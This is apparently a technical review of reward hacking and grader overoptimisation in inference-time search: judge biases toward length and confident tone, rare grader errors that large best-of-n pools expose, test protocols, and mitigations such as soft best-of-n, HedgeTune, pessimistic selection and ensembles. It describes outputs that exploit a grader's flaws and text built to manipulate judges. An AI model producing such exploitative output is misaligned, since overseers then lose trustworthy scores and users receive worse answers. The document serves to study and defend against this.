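No people rated the answers in this study. The test grader is a larger model in the same family as one of the two judges, and it uses the same rubrics as both.

Sharing a model family with the test grader seems to matter little. Qwen3-30B comes from a different developer than the test grader, yet it produced larger gains than GPT-OSS-20B in all twelve beam-search comparisons and all eight paired revision settings. If the gains had come mainly from quirks that the two GPT-OSS models share, GPT-OSS-20B should have produced the larger gains.

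The shared rubric is a more serious limitation. Suppose a rubric for a question about anaemia gives points for mentioning iron supplements, their side effects and a follow-up blood test. An answer that mentions all three in a confusing order, or next to a dangerous recommendation that the rubric doesn't cover, would score well with both the judge and the test grader, but a doctor might rate it badly. The study shows that judges can find answers that satisfy a rubric, but it is weaker evidence that those answers are better in ways the rubric leaves out.

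The rubric also gives the judge information it wouldn't usually have, because someone who asks a chatbot a medical question doesn't supply a list of what the answer should contain. Without that list, the judge would have to determine what matters, and its errors would probably be larger and more closely related to how an answer sounds.

### Which biases does selection amplify?

Language-model judges are sensitive to length and order, and Pombal and colleagues note that they also tend to favour text from their own model family. A bias can affect a search only if it favours some candidates over others.

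If one policy wrote all the candidates, a judge that prefers text from its own model family gives them all roughly the same bonus, which cancels out and leaves the winner unchanged. This preference distorts evaluation more than search, because in evaluation the judge may compare that policy with another one or with a person. Some rubric errors cancel in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter judge became too lenient when it assessed all the criteria in one call, especially on those in the early and middle parts of the list. The judge applies the same list in the same order to every answer to a question, so part of this error is common to all of them.

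Length does differ between candidates. Suppose a judge's score is quality plus half the answer's length, with both measured in standard deviations and unrelated to each other. The best of 4 answers is then on average 0.46 standard deviations longer than a typical answer. The best of 40 is 0.97 longer, which is longer than about 83% of the policy's answers. In both cases, the winner's quality is only 11% below what a perfect judge would achieve. A bias of this size therefore changes the output's style noticeably before it does much harm to quality, provided that the extra length is harmless. If people find very long answers worse, the loss grows as selection pushes the length up.

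Zhang and colleagues' best-of-n prompt includes an instruction not to reward an answer merely for being longer or more detailed. The instruction may help, but the study doesn't report the lengths of the chosen answers, so it is unclear how well it worked. A rubric makes this harder to determine, because a longer answer has more room to cover the rubric's items.

Selecting for a confident tone could do more damage than selecting for length, because wrong answers can be confident more often than right ones. Suppose a policy answers correctly 60% of the time and sounds confident in half of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. With four samples, a judge that can't check the facts and picks a confident answer whenever there is one would be right only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for a random pick. More samples would hardly change this, since four already include a confident answer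 97% of the time. A judge with the facts, or a rubric that lists them, has less need to rely on tone.

All of these biases can affect the scores of ordinary text that nobody wrote to exploit them. Judges can also give high scores to text that has no real content or that was designed to manipulate them.

### Does it help if the judge reasons before it scores?

The limited evidence so far doesn't clearly show that a language-model judge's mistakes are harder to exploit than a reward model's. They might be, because the judge, unlike a reward model, can write out an assessment before it gives a score, which could reveal a wrong calculation or a missing step.

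Pombal and colleagues came close to a direct comparison in Chinese-to-English translation. They ran MBR decoding with COMET, which outputs only a number, and with Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, two judges that also give a written assessment.

| Decoding | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 | 49.80 |
| MBR with COMET | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 | 48.87 |
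| MBR with Prometheus 2 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 46.99 |
| MBR with InstructScore | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 | 47.24 |

Like COMET, both judges gave much higher scores to their own choices. COMET's choices also improved slightly on both judges' scores, but the judges' choices got worse on COMET. If anything, COMET, the scalar metric, looks like the better grader here. But its training was specific to translation, Prometheus 2 is a small general-purpose judge, and no people rated these translations.

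Zhang and colleagues trained small policies using a judge's verdicts as rewards, and varied the order in which the judge wrote its critique and verdict. Writing the critique first, the format closest to reasoning before scoring, produced the best policy in only 3 of 16 settings. Writing the verdict first and then the critique was best in 12, counting ties. They suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it.

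One problem with this explanation is that a language model writes from left to right, so a critique that comes after the verdict can't influence it. A verdict followed by a critique should be no better than a verdict alone, yet the verdict alone was best in only 3 settings. Either the instruction to justify the verdict changes the verdict, or some of the differences are due to chance. The critiques were also brief, unlike the long reasoning that current models can produce, and the team switched off the judges' thinking mode in the search experiments. The results therefore don't show how well a judge that reasons at length would perform as $n$ grows.

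Judges and reward models also differ in how finely they score, and coarse scores limit how strongly a search can optimize. A reward model's scores almost never tie, so each extra sample can produce a new winner. A judge that gives whole numbers may give its top score to many answers. If one answer in ten gets 100, best-of-n with a very large $n$ in effect picks randomly from that tenth, and the KL divergence can't exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats. A bad answer that gets 100 by mistake then wins only as often as its share of the top-scoring answers. But coarse scores also don't separate very good answers from excellent ones, so they limit the possible gain as well as the damage.

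## How can one test whether a grader still measures what it should?

The most direct test is to run the search at several strengths and check the texts it selects against something other than the grader, such as human judgement or an answer key. More often, developers measure how well a grader agrees with people on a fixed set of responses. This takes less work and is informative about mild selection, but a grader that does well on such a set can still choose badly from a large pool.

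### Validity and reliability

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it supports the conclusion drawn from it. Psychologists use this distinction for traits such as personality, which they can't observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it to benchmarks, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language-model judges.

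A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable, and its readings are valid for finding out whether someone has lost weight, but not what they weigh. Validity therefore depends on how someone uses a score. If a grader agrees with people on 80% of pairs of ordinary responses, the higher-scoring response in such a pair is probably the better one. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses may not be good, because it may be of a kind that rarely appeared in the test.

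Agreement between graders doesn't establish validity either. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge meant to count false claims in the output of a group of AI agents. It counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, even when an agent was reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error when the researchers scored them in the same way.

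Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested how well seven judges assess whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Rewording a claim shouldn't change the verdict, but turning "may help some patients" into "helps patients" should. At a setting where the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits, they changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the correct verdict. They detected that a claim had been broadened to more cases 12 percentage points more often than that it had been made more confident. A search that uses such a judge may therefore do little to avoid overconfident text.

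These figures may understate how useful the judges are for ranking. Chen and colleagues asked for graded scores and used a cut-off to convert them to verdicts. A score that drops without crossing the cut-off counts as no change, but the drop could still change which output best-of-n selects.

### An error that ordinary testing misses

Suppose a grader gives a terrible response the top score once in every 1,000 responses, and otherwise ranks 80% of pairs correctly. About 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response. Even if the grader gets all of those pairs wrong, its accuracy falls from 80% to 79.8%. In a test with 1,000 pairs, chance typically moves the result by more than a percentage point, so nobody would notice the drop.

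The chance that a pool of $n$ responses contains at least one of these errors is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

The chance that the pool contains the terrible response is about 1% for best-of-10, 10% for best-of-100 and 63% for best-of-1,000. Whenever the pool contains it, the search returns it, because it gets the top score. The grader's accuracy on ordinary pairs is the same at every pool size. Its reliability is also the same, because it would give the terrible response the same top score every time.

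The calculation assumes that the error is equally likely on every prompt. If it instead affected every response to one prompt in 1,000 and no others, best-of-1,000 would fail on only 0.1% of prompts. Testers therefore need many different prompts as well as many responses.

Checking the winners of a search finds gross errors with far less reading than checking random responses. If people examine the best-of-1,000 winners for 300 prompts and find no gross errors, they can be 95% confident that the search fails this way on fewer than 1% of prompts. To reach the same conclusion from random responses, they would have to read about 300,000 without finding a gross error, because they would need to show that the error rate is below about one in 100,000. The first test still requires generating and scoring 300,000 responses, but people read only 300 of them.

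### Choosing among responses to the same prompt

Even without rare errors, a common measure of agreement can make a grader look better at selection than it is. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Across all the responses, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, but among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

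The overall correlation is higher because some prompts get good responses from every model and others get poor ones. Scoring responses to the first kind of prompt higher raises a judge's overall correlation, but it doesn't help choose between responses to the same prompt. Differences within prompts made up 26% of the variance in the judge's scores and 19% of the variance in the reference scores. By these figures, those differences account for only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47.

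Landesberg measures the usefulness of a choice by how much of the possible gain it achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{gold score of the chosen response} - \text{gold score of a random response}}{\text{gold score of the best response} - \text{gold score of a random response}}$$

Each term is an average over prompts. GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible gain, with a 95% interval from 18.9% to 23.3%. It gave both responses the same score in about two thirds of pairs, so the procedure often had to choose at random. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. The gain could be smaller in ordinary use, because GPT-5 was choosing between only two responses and some pairs included a deliberately unhelpful one. Landesberg reports that pairwise judging did not always help with four candidates.

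A grader that produces fewer ties can be more useful even if its individual verdicts are less accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings, but policies trained on them did better in seven of eight comparisons.

### Do benchmark scores predict results after selection?

In 2022, Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. They compared loss with the gold score at $n = 1{,}000$ and described the results as "some weak evidence" for this. All their reward models came from one family and learned from the same gold model, so the comparison is limited evidence about graders built in different ways.

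Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed. They used each model as the gold model for the other nine, giving 90 pairs. Accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the gain from best-of-n, measured by the same ratio as recovery, and at 0.64 with the gain from PPO. The 90 pairs aren't independent, because they come from only ten models. Those models also differ mainly in random label noise, whereas real graders can have quite different biases.

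Pairs of proxy and gold models with similar accuracy could still behave very differently. The gold score hardly fell as $n$ grew with one gold model, but fell for nearly every proxy with another. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a higher rank correlation with best-of-n results in mathematics (0.61) than accuracy on chat prompts did (0.29).

The largest study is by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. They tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 over seven tasks and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and average task performance. They sampled from Tulu 3 8B, an open model, at an early stage of its training, because stronger policies gave too many correct responses for the choice of reward model to matter much. This is good evidence that the benchmark predicts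 performance under mild selection from a mediocre policy, but 16 samples are too few to test for rare errors.

Some of the correlation may also come from including very poor graders. Malik and colleagues list individual results for 17 reward models, three of which scored poorly on the benchmark, including some deliberately trained on reversed preferences. The correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance is 0.92 across all 17 models but 0.66 without those three. The lower figure is more relevant to a developer choosing among reasonably good graders.

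The same 17 models also show why validity depends on use:

| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring, built on Llama | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Highest-scoring, built on Tulu | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Weaker, built on Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Lowest-scoring, built on Tulu | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The last two columns cover different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are valid. The Llama-based model was the best of the 17 for best-of-16, but PPO training with it barely improved on the original policy's score of 54.1. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, which came from different model families. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark designed to predict results after training, but it had the same problem. The three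 Llama-based models also scored highest of the 17 on its correctness tests, even though PPO worked better with most of the others.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested benchmark designs against much stronger selection. They ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems, using 14 reward models and two policies. They fitted a curve $f$ to the gold score and a curve $g$ to the proxy score, both as functions of $x$, the square root of the KL divergence, and measured the gap between them:

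$$\gamma = \frac{\int |f(x) - g(x)|\, dx}{\int f(x)\, dx}$$

A value of 0 means that the two curves coincide. They then measured how well each of 16 benchmark designs predicted $\gamma$. With the answer key as the gold score, a design that paired a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one by GPT-4 explained only 1 to 3% of the variance in $\gamma$. The best design, which used three correct and three wrong solutions from various models, explained 84 to 94%.

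Length probably explains much of the first design's failure. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could often pick the correct solution by preferring the shorter one. Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in the original RewardBench, where choosing the shorter response is correct for 59.7% of pairs. Across five public label sets, predictors using only surface features reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels.

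The 94% is probably somewhat too high as an estimate for new reward models, since it is the best result from 16 designs tested on only 14 models. But picking the best result can't explain most of the gap between the best and worst designs, which is far too large. That gap also helps reconcile this study with *RM-Bench* (2024), which reported that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark gave larger best-of-n gains in mathematics and code. A design like that benchmark's, with responses from one model rewritten in different styles, had a real but loose relationship with $\gamma$, explaining 32 to 41% of its variance.

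Smaller studies give less consistent results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which covers the preferences of individual users, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n and 0.37 with PPO. All its rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that it ranked only six reward models, far too few to distinguish 0.26 from zero. *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of 0.37 between accuracy on one benchmark and results after RLHF, but most of the accuracies were between 73% and 76%, so there was little variation to explain. When the score also included a check of the grader's written reasons, its correlation with those results was 0.95.

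Benchmarks are therefore useful for rejecting bad graders and making a shortlist, especially if the prompts resemble those in use and each prompt has several varied responses. They can't determine how large $n$ should be.

### A test protocol

1. Choose several levels of optimisation pressure, such as $n$ = 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, that extend past the level planned for use. For a tree search, vary the number of simulations, and for beam search, the width. Use prompts like those the system will receive. This step can reveal whether quality rises and then falls, but not what happens beyond the highest level or on other kinds of prompt.

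2. Have people or an answer key check the selected outputs. Raters shouldn't know which level produced a text, and should compare it with an ordinary sample from the same policy. They should also record gross failures separately, because a good average can hide them. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so a small decline can go unnoticed. Errors that the raters can't recognise also escape this check, as do solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning if the check covers only the answer.

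3. Add an automatic evaluator that wasn't trained on the same data as the grader and preferably works differently. It can cover far more outputs than people can, and may catch errors specific to the grader. But it may share other errors with the grader, so testers should compare its scores with the human ratings at high $n$, not only on ordinary samples.

4. Report the proxy and gold scores as separate curves. If the proxy score rises while the gold score levels off, further search is wasting computation; if the gold score falls, it is doing harm. When a value model guides the search, a third curve for the reward model's score helps separate the value model's errors from the reward model's. Average curves still hide rare failures and don't reveal whether a beam search has discarded every good candidate.

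5. Estimate the turning point and its uncertainty. Resample the prompts many times, with all the responses to a prompt kept together, and find the best $n$ each time. The spread of these estimates gives an interval. It includes the luck of which prompts were in the test, but not errors in the gold score.

Testers don't need new samples for every level. Gao and colleagues used an estimator that gets the whole curve from one pool of $N$ responses per prompt. Sort the responses from lowest to highest proxy score and let $g_i$ be the gold score of the response in position $i$. The expected gold score of best-of-$n$ is then

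$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, g_i$$

The fraction is the chance that response $i$ wins, which happens when a random draw of $n$ responses includes it and the other $n-1$ all rank below it. This works well with an answer key or an automatic evaluator. People can't rate every response in a large pool, so with human raters it is better to draw one winner per prompt at each level. The computation is still substantial, as Kim and colleagues needed more than 500,000 grader evaluations for each reward model.

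Estimates of the turning point are often very uncertain. For the stronger of the two invented graders in the earlier table, whose gold score peaks at about 1,400 samples, an error of up to 10% in $b$ could put the estimated peak anywhere from about 475 to 6,100. But choosing 475 when the true peak is at 6,100 loses only about 3% of the possible gain and saves more than 90% of the computation. If the gold score is still rising at the highest level tested, testers can report only that they found no turning point up to that level.

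*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) follows several of these steps. It compares three reward models on 1,000 prompts, with $n$ from 1 to 405, and plots the proxy and gold scores separately. The standard Bradley-Terry model had the highest normalised proxy score and the lowest gold score, so a developer who looked only at proxy scores would have picked the worst of the three. However, the gold score came from another reward model, apparently trained on the same collection of feedback as the three graders, so it may share their errors.

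### When there is no trustworthy check

Neither people nor an answer key can provide a good gold score for some texts, such as a long research argument with a subtle flaw or a forecast about events ten years away.

An expert can plant an error in a text that the search selected, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing a step in the argument, and then check whether the grader's score falls. The expert needs to know only that the edit made the text worse, not how good the original was. Chen and colleagues used human annotators in this way to decide which edits should change a verdict. If the score doesn't fall, the grader has missed a flaw that matters. The test covers only the flaws that experts think to plant, so a grader that passes may still miss others.

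One can also run the full protocol on easier tasks with known answers. This can expose a bad grader with little effort, but success may not carry over to harder tasks, as Yu and colleagues' results in mathematics suggest.

Testers can also check whether two very different graders disagree more as $n$ grows. Growing disagreement means at least one of them is becoming less trustworthy on the selected texts, though it doesn't show which. These tests can show that a grader is invalid for a particular search, but passing them doesn't show that it is valid. Without a better check, the safest choice is to search no harder than has been shown to work on the most similar tasks with trustworthy answers.

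## What reduces exploitation of the grader during search?

The simplest remedy is to search less, using a sample of trustworthy scores to decide where to stop. Other methods penalise unfamiliar text, combine several graders, let the search revise earlier choices, or retrain the grader. Some of these prevent most of the loss that occurs in best-of-$n$ with a very large pool, but it is less clear that they beat best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$.

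### Softer selection

Best-of-n always returns the candidate with the highest score. Soft best-of-n draws one of the $n$ candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of candidate $i$. At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, recommend the method as a hedge because a decoder with a large pool of candidates can lower $\lambda$ instead of reducing $n$.

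Their analysis replaces each score with its position in the ranking, from 0 to 1, which greatly limits the influence of a single extreme score. Suppose ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1, and one faulty response in a pool of 1,000 scores 10 points above the average. With raw scores and $\lambda = 1$, soft best-of-n returns the faulty response about 93% of the time. With ranking positions and $\lambda = 10$, it does so 1% of the time, even though it favors high scorers among the other 999 more strongly.

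Best-of-Poisson makes the number of candidates random. The decoder draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one so that there is always a candidate, and runs best-of-n with the result. The winner's position $u$ in the ranking then has the density

$$q_\mu(u) = (\mu u + 1)\, e^{\mu (u-1)}$$

Khalaf and colleagues show that the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average position. Ordinary best-of-n is also close. Best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.636 nats, and the minimum for the same average position is 0.617. The practical advantage of best-of-Poisson is probably that $\mu$ can take any positive value, while $n$ has to be a whole number. A random $n$ does not by itself protect against exploitation of the grader, and in the experiments true reward under best-of-Poisson rose and fell much as it did under best-of-n.

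### Finding the turning point with HedgeTune

HedgeTune chooses $n$, $\lambda$ or $\mu$ from a sample of responses that have both a proxy score and a true score. It converts the proxy scores to ranking positions, which gives an estimate of the average true quality $\bar{q}(u)$ at each position. It then looks for the setting at which a little more selection would no longer change the expected true quality. For best-of-n, this means solving

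$$\int_0^1 \bar{q}(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0$$

The factor $1 + n \ln u$ is positive when the position $u$ is above $e^{-1/n}$ and negative when it is below. At $n = 10$ the boundary is 0.905, so raising $n$ further helps only if responses above that position are better, after weighting, than those below it. The algorithm solves the equation with a standard root-finding method and rounds the answer to a whole number.

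Suppose true quality is $\bar{q}(u) = u - \tfrac{1}{2}u^{50}$. Quality then rises along most of the ranking, peaks at $u \approx 0.94$, and drops to 0.5 at the top. The equation gives $n = 11.25$, so HedgeTune would choose 11.

| Samples | 1 | 11 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true quality | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

Soft best-of-n also avoids the decline, but it doesn't raise the peak in this example. With an unlimited pool and the best $\lambda$, it reaches 0.82, slightly less than best-of-11.

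In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single Reddit prompt and constructed a true reward that matched the proxy except among the top-scoring responses, where it fell as the proxy rose. When the mismatch was confined to the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples. The comparison gives both methods the same $n$, but a developer could also have reduced $n$, which would have saved computation.

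A more realistic test used a reward model trained on human preferences as the gold score and proxies with only 44 million parameters, some trained with a quarter of the labels corrupted. Where the gold score rose and then fell, tuning $n$ or $\mu$ stopped the search at the peak, and with soft best-of-n the score reached the peak and did not decline afterwards. For proxies that disagreed with the gold score throughout, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the grader.

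Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that a main limitation of HedgeTune is that it needs true scores. They suggest that a language-model judge or a more expensive reward model could supply them, but HedgeTune would then find the turning point for that judge, not for people. The sample also has to be large, because a turning point near $n = 1{,}000$ depends on responses in the top thousandth of the ranking. Root-finding also assumes that quality has at most one turning point, which isn't guaranteed with real graders.

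### Pessimistic selection

In best-of-n, $n$ must be large enough for the pool to contain a good response but small enough to keep out the grader's worst errors. Huang and colleagues handle these requirements separately with a rule called InferenceTimePessimism, which has one setting for the size of the pool and another for how strongly to trust the score.

The decoder draws $N$ responses and gives each a weight:

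$$w(y) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{r(x,y) - \theta}{\beta}\right\}$$

The procedure sets the cut-off $\theta$ so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. A larger $\beta$ spreads the choice over more of the responses. The procedure approximates the policy that maximises the proxy score minus a penalty on chi-squared divergence. Chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in a response's probability much more heavily than KL divergence does.

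Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.02. The cut-off is then 0.8, and a perfect score gets a weight of 10, so no response becomes more than about ten times as likely as it was under the policy. If one in every 1,000 responses is terrible but gets the top score, the rule returns such a response at most about 1% of the time, however large $N$ becomes. Best-of-1,000 would return one 63% of the time. A fairer comparison is best-of-14, which selects about equally hard on average and returns one 1.4% of the time. Most of the protection therefore comes from milder selection, but the new rule keeps that protection as $N$ grows.

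How well any such method can do depends on how well the policy covers good answers. For a target policy $\pi^*$ that writes good answers, Huang and colleagues measure coverage by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A low $C$ is good. If the policy is right 1% of the time and $\pi^*$ is the same policy restricted to right answers, $C$ is 100. With $\varepsilon^2$ as the grader's mean squared error on the policy's ordinary responses, pessimistic selection falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most a constant times

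$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

The middle and last terms are the losses from too much and too little caution, respectively. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ balances them and leaves a shortfall proportional to $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. Huang and colleagues prove that no method restricted to sampling and scoring can guarantee a better rate. Best-of-n with the ideal $n$ guarantees only about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these two rates are 0.10 and 0.22.

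For a fixed $\beta$, the guarantee holds at every sufficiently large $N$, while the corresponding bound for best-of-n gets worse without limit. Huang and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonicity. The name slightly overstates the property because, as they say in a footnote, quality can still fall as $N$ grows, though never below the guaranteed level. The best $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a developer usually doesn't know.

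The experiments show a clear benefit with a weak grader but little benefit with a good one. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over the policy alone for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with up to 8,192 samples per problem.

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimistic | GSM8K, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9 | −5.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
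| Gemma, 2 billion | 5.6 | 4.1 | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.0 | 12.1 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 12.4 | 13.1 | 26.7 | 21.7 |

Only the difference for OASST on GSM8K is well outside the margins of error. Pessimistic selection was also run with its best $\beta$, while best-of-n had to use all 8,192 samples, far more than is ideal with a bad grader. On MATH, replacing OASST with the Llama reward model raised the lift by 38 points under either selection rule, much more than changing the rule ever did.

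Huang and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the small differences. When answers are simply right or wrong, restricting the policy to right answers raises the probability of each by the same factor, and best-of-n with a suitable $n$ is nearly optimal. They expect pessimism to help more when quality has finer grades, as with the correctness of a whole proof, but leave testing this to future work.

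### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Pessimistic selection limits how much more likely a response can become, but it treats two responses with the same score alike, even if one looks normal and the other bizarre. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of responses that look unlike the policy's usual output.

Their method, caution, reverses an idea from reinforcement learning. Some learning agents explore by seeking out situations in which a small network makes bad predictions, because bad predictions are a sign of novelty. Caution treats the same sign as a reason for distrust. It trains a small predictor $P$ to reproduce the reward model's internal activations $T$ at one layer, using ordinary responses from the policy. Since the predictor never sees unusual responses in training, it should be worse at reproducing the activations they cause. The adjusted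 score is

$$r_{\text{adjusted}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, \lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2$$

Training the predictor requires prompts and samples from the policy but no human labels. Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring the response with the reward model.

Yu, Wu and Block tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and the OASST reward model, at up to 512 samples. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks test it on unfamiliar problems. Each cell gives peak accuracy, then accuracy at 512 samples.

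| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline and raised the peak by about three points, which a smaller $n$ alone couldn't have done. The paper's text describes accuracy as rising steadily with $n$, but the table shows it falling 1.5 points from its peak.

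On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty, so it is hard to interpret the result as a repair of the reward model. Choosing the most typical response resembles a majority vote, which often does well in mathematics because right answers agree with each other more than wrong ones do. Comparing the method with a majority vote over the same samples would help separate this effect from a repair of the reward model.

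Formatting may also account for some of the gain. The prompts ask for the final answer after a special marker. On one problem, the response that the reward model scores highest out of 1,000 is long, wrong and lacks the marker. On another, the response that the adjusted score ranks first is short, correct and properly formatted. Selecting responses with the reward model gives an accuracy of only 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, which is so low that many of the selected responses may have had no readable answer. A check for the marker would have removed those responses with almost no extra computation.

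Predicting the reward model's activations worked better than predicting a random network's output. With the random network as the target, accuracy at 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best setting of caution in the same test. Larger predictors reproduced the activations more accurately but gave worse results. Yu, Wu and Block suggest that the larger predictors had also become good at predicting the activations for unusual responses. A developer therefore can't pick the best predictor by its training loss.

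Caution penalises unfamiliar solutions, so if the policy usually makes the same mistake on some kind of problem, the method won't penalise that mistake but may penalise a rare correct solution. It therefore suits problems on which the policy's typical behaviour is already decent.

### Several graders

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. Averaging the scores can handle rare errors badly. Suppose each of five graders gives 10 undeserved points to one in 1,000 responses, each grader errs on different responses, and quality has a spread of 1. Averaging cuts the bonus to 2 points, but five times as many responses get one as with a single grader. Among 1,000 samples, the highest-scoring response is still one with a bonus nearly half the time.

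Taking the lowest of the five scores removes such a bonus unless all five graders make the same mistake. Another conservative rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested both rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) and found that they practically eliminated overoptimisation under best-of-n, even with a quarter of the labels corrupted. Both rules require one scoring pass per grader, and with the lowest-score rule, an overly low score from a single grader can cause a good response to be rejected.

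Shared errors limit how much an ensemble helps, and adding more graders with the same flaw doesn't reduce them. If a tenth of each grader's errors are common to all five, the lowest-score rule still overrates one response in 10,000. Best-of-1,000 then fails on about 10% of prompts, compared with 63% for a single grader, but best-of-10,000 still fails on about 63%.

Graders trained in similar ways are likely to share such flaws, for example a preference for length learned from the same comparisons. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members had similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in the final training stage. In the translation results, combining metrics also helped, but separately trained metrics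 still overrated the same texts. Khalaf and colleagues (2025) list ensembles among methods that have had varying success.

### Keeping some lower-ranked branches

The remedies so far mostly apply to finished responses. A step-by-step search can also discard every good branch because of a single bad ranking. Yu, Li and Wang documented how verifier-guided search falls behind repeated sampling and looked for ways to make the search less dependent on the verifier.

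Stochastic selection is one way to reduce exploitation of the grader. The search draws the surviving candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always keeping the highest-ranked ones. This raised selection accuracy by 1.6 to 11.8 points in what Yu, Li and Wang describe as a preliminary investigation.

Suppose the verifier ranks the only good branch second of two. A search that always keeps the top-ranked branch will discard the good one every time it is run. Stochastic selection that keeps the second branch 40% of the time has a 92% chance of keeping the good one in at least one of five independent searches. But if the verifier ranks the good branch first, the same method discards it in 40% of single searches. Stochastic selection is therefore most useful when the decoder can run several searches and check their answers, and less useful when it must return the result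 of just one.

### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a decoder that can delete tokens it has already written. It moves up and down the tree of partial texts at random. From a text $s$, the odds of each possible move are proportional to

$$\text{add token } a:\ \ \pi(a \mid s)\, V(s,a) \qquad\qquad \text{delete the last token}:\ \ V(s)$$

A low value for the current text makes going back unlikely in absolute terms, but what matters is the comparison with the texts that could follow. If the current text has a high value and all its continuations have low ones, its value was probably too high, and the decoder tends to back out. (The version in the proofs also pauses half the time, a technical device that makes the random walk settle down.)

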